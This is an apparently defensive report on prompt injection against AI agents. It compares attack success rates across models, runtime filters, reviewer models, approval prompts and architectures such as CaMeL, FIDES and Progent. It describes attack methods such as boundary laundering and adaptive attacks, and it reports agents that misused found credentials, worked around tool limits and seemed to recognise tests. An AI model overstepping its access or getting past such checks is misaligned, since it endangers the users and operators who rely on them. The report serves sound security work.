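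VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. This suggests that most of the protection came from the safeguards and that another company's product using the same model might not have it. Two months later, Claude Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

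The Opus 5 card also compares models from several developers on a more general test by Gray Swan. In the table, the figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder, and the figures for the other models come from *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
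| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5 did. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but an outside company devised the test, and Shaikh and Montaruli also found recent Claude models more resistant than GPT-5.5. Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but sees clear progress in specific cases, a view that fits these figures.

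Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. In separate tests of agents without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Resisting injected text and refusing a malicious user are different properties, so a company whose users might be hostile needs to test both.

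OpenAI's published results are narrower. VentureBeat reports that the card for GPT-5.5, from April, covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It gives a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers cannot compare it directly with an attack success rate. A test of known attacks can show that a developer has fixed old problems, but it provides little evidence about new attacks or attacks adapted to the defence in use.

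The available comparisons for Google's models come from other developers and researchers. The Decoder reports that in the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In COPEX, Gemini 3.1 followed hostile instructions in files in 93.3% of trials. Google has since released newer models, so neither result describes its current products.

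### Tool misuse without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority even when nobody has tried to deceive it. Suppose the assistant can't open one of the issues it has to summarise, but a colleague has left an administrator's password in the file store. The assistant might use the password to finish the task. To test for this, the company can plant such a password, give the assistant a task that is difficult or impossible without it, and check whether anyone logged in with it.

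Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of real cases. In these, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. They show that unintended actions occur outside tests designed to provoke them, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

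Anthropic has also deliberately tested for such misuse. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic réduit les évasions d'IA avec sécurité renforcée*, a secondhand account in French, the researchers built 26 environments, each with an intentional security mistake. The agent had a routine maintenance task, sometimes impossible to finish within the rules, and could find credentials, files or imitation web services outside its permitted area. The researchers tested six models without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

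The models looked at forbidden resources in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The recent models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Counting every look as a violation would give a much higher rate than counting only misuse, so a company needs to decide beforehand where the assistant's authority ends.

These tests need reliable containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models have reached real organisations' systems during an evaluation.

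### When the model recognises a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it would in real use. In Anthropic's test with deliberate security mistakes, the recent models voiced suspicion in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% to 36% for the two older models. HeadTopics does not make clear what they were suspicious of. If they suspected a test, the fall in misuse may partly reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater adherence to limits. According to HeadTopics, the researchers had difficulty explaining the fall, although training seems to have played a part.

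Testers can make a test harder to recognise by filling the test file store with hundreds of invented contracts and ordinary correspondence. A store that holds only three documents, one of them named "secret", looks artificial. Testers can also search the transcripts for runs in which the model's output mentions a possible test, and report those results separately. The transcripts may not show every run that the model treated as a possible test, so testers should also review records of the assistant's real work for unauthorised actions.

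## How well do filters and approval prompts stop attacks at run time?

Even after testing, a company's assistant will process text that no tester has seen. A *runtime guardrail* checks, limits or blocks an agent's inputs or actions while the agent is running. In the planted-issue attack, the company can place one guardrail where the tracker returns the stranger's text and another where the model proposes to email the contract to an outside address.

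| Check | What it receives | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | The tracker's whole reply | Any injection, if the model ignores the marks | A little extra text, no interruptions |
| Classifier on incoming text | The text of each issue | Instructions that look like ordinary business text | A short delay for each item, and false alarms |
| Second model | The employee's request and the proposed email | Harmful actions that seem to fit the request | Another model call before the action, and some wrong blocks |
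| Gateway rule | The tool's name, its arguments and the caller's account | Harm done through a permitted tool or recipient | Almost no delay, but someone has to write the rules and handle exceptions |
| Human approval | Whatever the dialog shows | Anything off the screen, or that the employee does not read | A wait and an interruption every time |

### Marking and classifying incoming text

*Spotlighting* is a well-known form of marking, in which the host tags outside text as data. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the employee's request after the tool result so that the model returns to that task. Both add little overhead, but the planted paragraph still reaches the model.

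An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on harmless text and known attacks. Examples include PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI. The classifier estimates whether the issue contains an injection without seeing the employee's request. This makes some cases hard to judge. For example, a sentence asking for a copy of a contract could come from an attacker or an auditor.

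The host can drop a flagged issue, hold it for review or pass it on with a warning. mcp-context-protector, a free tool from Trail of Bits, sits between the host and a server, filters the server's replies with Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit and quarantines suspicious ones until a person reviews them. Claude Code uses warnings instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans files, web pages and tool results. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a note telling the agent to be suspicious and return to the user's request.

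### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks make up a tiny share of what most agents read, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents read a million items, 100 of which are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious items and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
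|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious items | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless items | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or fewer than one in 100. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to review them all. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless item in about 10,500, there would be as many false alarms as real ones. Developers can reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

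If the host drops flagged items automatically, nobody has to review them, but the agent loses text it needs when a flag is wrong. With a 1% false-alarm rate, there is about a 13% chance of losing at least one issue in a week with 14 harmless customer issues. Adding a warning instead does less damage when the flag is wrong, but it works only if the model follows the warning.

### A second model that checks actions

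Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that reviews proposed actions before they run. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decisions.

In the office example, the reviewer would see the employee's request to send a summary to the support team and the assistant's attempt to send a contract to a stranger, but not the planted issue. The mismatch between the request and the attempt is enough to block the email. The reviewer would be less useful if the attacker only wanted the assistant to put a false claim in the summary, because the email would still go to the right people.

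To limit delay, Claude Code skips the review for actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. The remaining actions go through a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. Only those it flags go to a slower second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
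|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the mistaken blocks but misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the change's history. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such dangerous actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

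Anthropic also hired two outside companies to test auto mode and published their results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement extended beyond known examples.

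Trajectory Labs tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against three recent Claude models, no attack succeeded in auto mode and only 0.09% succeeded without it. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all the protection, so these results show little about what auto mode's reviewer adds. A reviewer's effect is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review reduced attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version. The attackers had optimised their texts against an older Claude model rather than any of the models or reviewers tested, so a more determined attacker might do better.

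### Rules at a gateway

A gateway can apply a fixed rule, such as refusing any email to an address outside the company. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it would block the email requested in the planted issue however the attacker worded the issue. But it would also block replies to customers, and it would not stop the agent from posting public comments on the tracker.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for putting such checks in code. The researchers tested nine set-ups against a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked the model's answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted those secrets, which are easier for a filter to recognise than a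 contract.

Rules also become less reliable when a model has to work out which tools they cover. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy for MCP servers that sorts tools into categories such as spending money, sending information and deleting things. The user sets each category to "allow", "ask" or "never". On a deliberately difficult set of tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% that it should not have. When the proxy asked the user about uncertain cases, the share of tools it failed to stop fell to 11%, but unnecessary prompts or blocks rose to 7%.

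The proxy sorts tools by their names, descriptions and parameters, but Yan did not test it with misleading ones. A malicious server could describe a tool that deletes files as one that only reads them. Yan concludes that the proxy is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises to get past a particular defence. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, had not developed most of the defences themselves. Three defences relied on prompting, three on training, four on classifiers and two on information hidden from the attacker. Some were designed to stop harmful requests from users, not prompt injection.

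The researchers gave the attackers generous resources:

- A search program had up to 800 tries in each scenario. A language model proposed new texts based on how earlier ones had done, and for the classifiers it also received their confidence scores.
- Another program trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five tries per example in each round of training.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

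Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. The table shows results for the search program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column is the median number of tries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the program never succeeded.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries |
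|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and flags a possible attack if the agent still makes the same tool calls. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not fully stop attacks either.

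The fixed attack column shows results for one standard text, while an attack in the adaptive column counted as successful if any of up to 800 texts worked. Some of the increase comes from the number of tries, so the 71% for PIGuard does not mean that 71% of injections get past it. When attackers can try repeatedly, though, the adaptive figure is closer to the actual risk.

The human attackers did even better than the search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the program had only one run.

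### Later tests with fewer tries

An attacker on the public tracker would have less information than the search program. He could not see a classifier's score, though he might notice whether the contract had arrived. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences under conditions closer to the attacker's. Its program received only each injection's success rate and had six rounds to improve the injection. The same text also had to work for several different user requests.

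Adapted attacks still succeeded much more often than fixed ones. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. The success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's detector and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a newer defence that uses a language model to remove injections from incoming text. Two of the researchers had helped develop PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak. Defences that restrict the agent's actions or the flow of data generally held up better.

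Attack success against PIGuard rose only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a developer who tested a new filter only on that model could report a near-zero attack success rate even if the filter did nothing.

The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An attacker can then add an ordinary-looking entry to the list, leaving little for a filter to detect if it looks for suspicious instructions. The company can therefore reduce its risk by asking the assistant to summarise the issues rather than deal with them.

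### What training adds

A developer can also train a model to ignore instructions in tool results, as a complement to the other checks. If an attacker plants a paragraph telling the model to send an email, a classifier may remove it before the model reads it. If the classifier misses it, training makes the model less likely to obey, and a second model or a gateway can still block the email.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with this training, reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%. The search program still succeeded in 96% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the original model, but it needed a median of 37 tries instead of 14. Adding PIGuard raised the median to 93 tries and lowered the success rate to 64%.

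Newer models resist attacks better, but a public competition in 2026 still found weaknesses in all 13 frontier models it covered. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks.

Earlier training was probably limited by its use of a fixed collection of attacks. Research on image recognition suggests that training works better when the attacks improve along with the model. *CoER* (2026) applies this idea to agents by training an attacker and a defender against each other. This should prepare the defender for a wider range of attacks, though it can still face an attack unlike any that the attacker produced during training.

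### Approval fatigue

Human approval seems like a strong check because the employee knows what she asked for. It is also her last chance to stop the attack, since the summary she receives afterwards may look normal.

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to occasional, meaningful decisions.

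Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, which gave it an interest in the outcome.

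People did better in Yan's independent study. Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The task was easier than Anthropic's because the prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. In real use, a dangerous action may come after hundreds of harmless ones.

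One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most participants allowed the call, and many travellers would welcome it. If it is left out of the count, participants who had to approve each action let through about 32% of the unrequested actions instead of 40%.

Better detection did not solve the problem in Yan's study. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. A third group set rules in advance but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, though the difference from the second group may be due to chance.

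The design of an approval prompt can make careful review nearly impossible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products whose prompts contain only the question "Allow this action?" Showing the full command may not help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval.

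An approval prompt is more useful if it appears rarely and explains what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone and giving stronger warnings when it cannot. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a design that links each proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect. The office assistant could send summaries to colleagues without asking. Before emailing an outsider, it could stop and show the full address and a note that the message contains text from a company contract.

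A refusal also has to keep the agent from doing the same thing another way. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.

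### Why keep an imperfect filter?

Nasr and colleagues broke every classifier they tested but still recommend classifiers as a limited part of a broader defence. Many attackers copy a known text and move on if it fails, and a classifier can stop some of them using few resources. It also makes a persistent attacker work harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46. The extra tries are a small obstacle for a program but a larger one for someone who must open a new issue each time and wait for an employee to request a summary.

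Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. A single alarm about a customer's issue is probably false, but 30 alarms in one day about issues from the same new account are a good reason to investigate. The company gets no such warning if the attacker can test attacks elsewhere. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector can all be downloaded, so an attacker who guesses which one the company uses can refine a text on his own computer and submit only the version that passes.

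A filter that deletes everything it flags can also do more harm than good, as PIGuard's effect on completed tasks shows. For the office assistant, it makes more sense to pass on most flagged issues with a warning, record the alarms by account, and block email to outsiders with a separate rule. An employee can then review an unusual cluster of alarms instead of checking thousands of individual issues.

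## Can an agent be built so that a successful injection does little harm?

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that reads untrusted content will eventually encounter instructions planted by an outsider. Filters and approval prompts will miss some of them. A company can therefore also limit what the office assistant could read, change or send if its model obeyed the planted issue. Ordinary access controls provide many of these limits. Several research groups have gone further and redesigned the agent so that conventional code, rather than the model, decides whether untrusted text may influence an action.

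### Narrow credentials and isolated tools

Security engineers try to give each program only the access its task requires, a principle known as *least privilege*. The weekly summary requires only permission to read issues and email one team, but the assistant can also access contracts because it uses the employee's own account.

| Measure | For the weekly summary | What an injection could still do |
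|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for each task | A short-lived token for reading issues, and no access to the file store | Misuse whatever the token allows |
| Read-only tools | The assistant can list issues but not comment on or close them | Leak data through another tool |
| Isolated execution | Each local server runs in a sandbox with only the files it needs | Damage or steal what is in the sandbox |
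| Restricted outbound connections | The sandbox can contact only the tracker and the email service | Send data out through one of those two services |

Separate credentials give the strongest protection here. If the assistant has no token for the file store, the file store will reject the search for the contract, whatever the model has read. This is less convenient for the employee, who has to start a new task with different credentials when she has a question about a contract.

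Read-only tools protect data from changes but not necessarily from theft. A tool that only fetches web pages can leak part of a contract if the model puts that text in the address it requests.

Isolation also fails if something outside the sandbox uses data the agent has written without checking it, as Cline's release job did with a shared cache. Outbound restrictions have to cover the machine that would send the data out, which may not be the one running the agent, as in EchoLeak.

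### Pinning definitions, addresses and packages

These limits depend on the company knowing what it has connected. It can detect changes to the approved tool definitions by pinning them, which means storing a fingerprint to compare against later versions. The fingerprint should cover every field the model reads, including parameter descriptions. The company should also pin the server's address and the exact packages that a local server runs.

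Kraishan recommends that clients do this themselves instead of relying on the official registry. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, servers return their tool lists in a consistent order. This makes the job slightly easier, because a host that fingerprints the whole list should see fewer false alarms from harmless reordering. A host that reuses a stored list should check each fresh copy before any of it enters the model's context.

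When a fingerprint doesn't match, the host can disable the tool and show a reviewer the old and new text side by side. Legitimate updates will cause most of these interruptions.

### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text away from the planner

Narrow credentials don't help when a task really does need private data, outside text and a way to send messages. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) for such tasks in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

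- A *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the results of the tool calls.
- A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises information. It has no tools.
- An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and records where each value came from.

For the weekly summary, the privileged model might write this:

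```python
issues = list_issues(opened_since="2026-10-05")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these issues", issues)
send_email(to="support@example.com", body=summary)
```

The interpreter fetches the issues, including the planted one, and passes them to the quarantined model. That model may be misled by the stranger's text and write in the summary that a contract has to go to an outside address. But no line of the program searches the file store, and the quarantined model can't add one, so the attack stops there without the interpreter having to refuse anything.

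A refusal becomes necessary when the employee's own request includes the dangerous step. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the latest contract to the contact named in the newest issue:

```python
issues = list_issues(opened_since="2026-10-05")
contact = quarantined_model("Find the contact in the newest issue", issues)
contract = search_files("latest customer contract")
send_email(to=contact, body=contract)
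```

The stranger now only has to open an issue that names his own address as the contact. The program would stay the same, but the contract would go to him. CaMeL addresses this with *capabilities*, labels that the interpreter attaches to every value to record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

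| Argument of `send_email` | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient: the stranger's address | The tracker, through the quarantined model | Anyone |
| Body: the contract | The file store | The company's employees |

The interpreter blocks the fourth line. A policy can deny the call because the recipient's address came from text that strangers can write, or because the recipient isn't among the people allowed to read the contract. The same checks would stop the contract from going to a genuine customer unless the employee typed the address herself and the company listed that customer among the contract's readers.

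*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a program that the privileged model wrote from trusted information. Outside text can still determine which branch runs. If the program alerts an engineer whenever an issue is urgent, a stranger can trigger the alert by writing an urgent issue.

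The guarantee also depends on accurate labels, and the current interpreter can miss some cases where a value depends on untrusted text. Suppose a program sets `is_customer` to `False` and changes it to `True` only if the quarantined model finds a customer number in an issue. If the model finds none, the interpreter may still label `is_customer` as trusted, even though the stranger's text determined its value.

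### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates industrial maintenance tasks to four specialised agents. They ran 112 tasks with each of five models and gave every agent its own CaMeL protection. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

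Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to finish the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in a tool's result can make another call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. Some agents also received data for a nearby date range or a different machine, and their programs treated it as the data they had requested. The researchers had to add the format of each tool's results to its description because the privileged model can't see the results.

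These tests ran without any policies, because the results would have depended on which ones the researchers chose. The 21.6 points therefore exclude harmless tasks that a policy would block. Nikolaou and colleagues turned policies on and ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked at least 17 others, all of them harmless. The comparison has no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks the model would have failed anyway.

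### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack.

1. The database agent returned the records, including the planted text. Its privileged model never read them.
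2. The coordinator's program had its quarantined model summarise the records and pasted the summary into a message for the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as trusted text.
4. That model wrote a program that sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

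The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the contents of the variables.

They tested both designs with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so the test provides little evidence of what CaMeL adds to the newest models. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped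 develop CaMeL.

### FIDES: labels that restrict the next action

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If the sales and legal teams may read a contract, and the legal and support teams may read a complaint, only the legal team may read a summary of both.

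When the tracker returns the week's issues, FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can have an isolated second model summarise the text, then pass the summary to `send_email` without reading it. The planning model can also open the variable itself, but its context then becomes untrusted. In the planted-issue attack, the planning model might open the issues, follow the stranger's instructions and find the contract. FIDES would still block the email, because its policy forbids consequential actions chosen in an untrusted context. A confidentiality policy would also block it, since the stranger isn't authorised to read the contract.

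Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can block direct flows of data to people who aren't allowed to read it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential contract is about to expire, the supplier could infer the upcoming expiry from receiving the email, whatever the email says.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with them on. The researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

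The protection meant that agents completed far fewer tasks. Averaged across AgentDojo's four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies, and FIDES completed 50% with them. The ordinary agent completed only 42% under similar policies, so hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss. FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The paper's introduction reports a much smaller loss, 6.3%, for the variables alone with policies off. Its GPT-4o results show a loss of 23.7 points in that setup, so the lower figure may come from o1.

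### Progent: permissions that shrink unless someone approves

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the model read everything and restricts only its tool calls. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules before the agent starts. For the weekly summary, the rules might allow `list_issues` with any recent date and `send_email` to the support team's address. Conventional code checks every call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows.

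The agent may learn during a task that it needs more access, so the language model can propose new rules after a tool call. It may have read the planted issue by then. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a *narrowing* when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a *narrowing* if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests this for every possible tool and argument. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an *expansion* and needs approval. If the stranger's text leads the model to propose a rule that allows email to his address, the solver will detect the expansion, but a careless employee could still approve it.

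With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the figure doesn't measure its guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that a reviewer would see few requests.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. This is plausible because Progent doesn't hide any data from the model. For the same reason, an attacker whose injection succeeds can still misuse any call the policy allows. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to customers and the rules let it email any of them, a hostile customer could receive another customer's contract.

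### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are programs that a developer has to build into an agent or place in front of its tools. Meta proposed a design rule that needs no new software. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably:

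- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third item also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting issues. If a task needs all three items on the list, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

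Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with an imaginary Email-Bot that summarises messages from various senders, searches the inbox and sends replies. The bot is useful and quite ordinary, but like the office assistant it has all three properties, so under the rule both would need supervision or have to lose a function.

A diagram that accompanies the rule labels every combination of two properties "safe", but some combinations still allow harm. An agent without access to private data could still post a stranger's text on the company's public tracker. The rule also applies only within a single session, so an attack could span two. The assistant might copy a planted instruction into an internal note, and a later session might read that note as trusted text.

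### Guarantees and costs compared

| System | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add a tool call to the plan | Trusted request and tool descriptions; accurate labels | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, with policies off |
| FIDES | No consequential action from an untrusted context; no direct flow of data to people who may not read it | Trusted request and tool descriptions; correct labels and policies | From 84% to 50% of tasks with GPT-4o |
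| Progent | The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval | Honest request; sound first policy; careful approver | About as many tasks completed, with GPT-4o |
| Rule of Two | No unsupervised session combines all three properties | Correct classification; no hidden link between sessions | Depends on which property the company removes |

The percentages come from different models, tasks and settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They suggest that hiding outside text from the planner reduces task completion more than restricting its tool calls does. CaMeL and FIDES lost fewer tasks with stronger models. All the figures come from simulated tasks, so a company would have to run its own tasks with and without the protection to learn how many it would lose.

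### Who writes the policies

A guarantee depends on how well someone has written the rules that specify which tools are consequential, which data outsiders can write and who may read each document.

Progent has a language model write rules for each task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that manual policies are prone to error and that a hostile tool result might lead Progent to loosen its rules. The expansion check addresses the risk of loosened rules as long as the approver is careful. To limit errors in manual policies, Progent lets a company set a few fixed rules, such as a ban on emailing contracts, that the automatically written ones can't override, but the company still has to write those fixed rules correctly.

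Some rules concern the whole task, such as requiring a manager to approve a contract before the assistant emails it. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express such rules. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which checks the privileged model's program before any of it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. It returns any such path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

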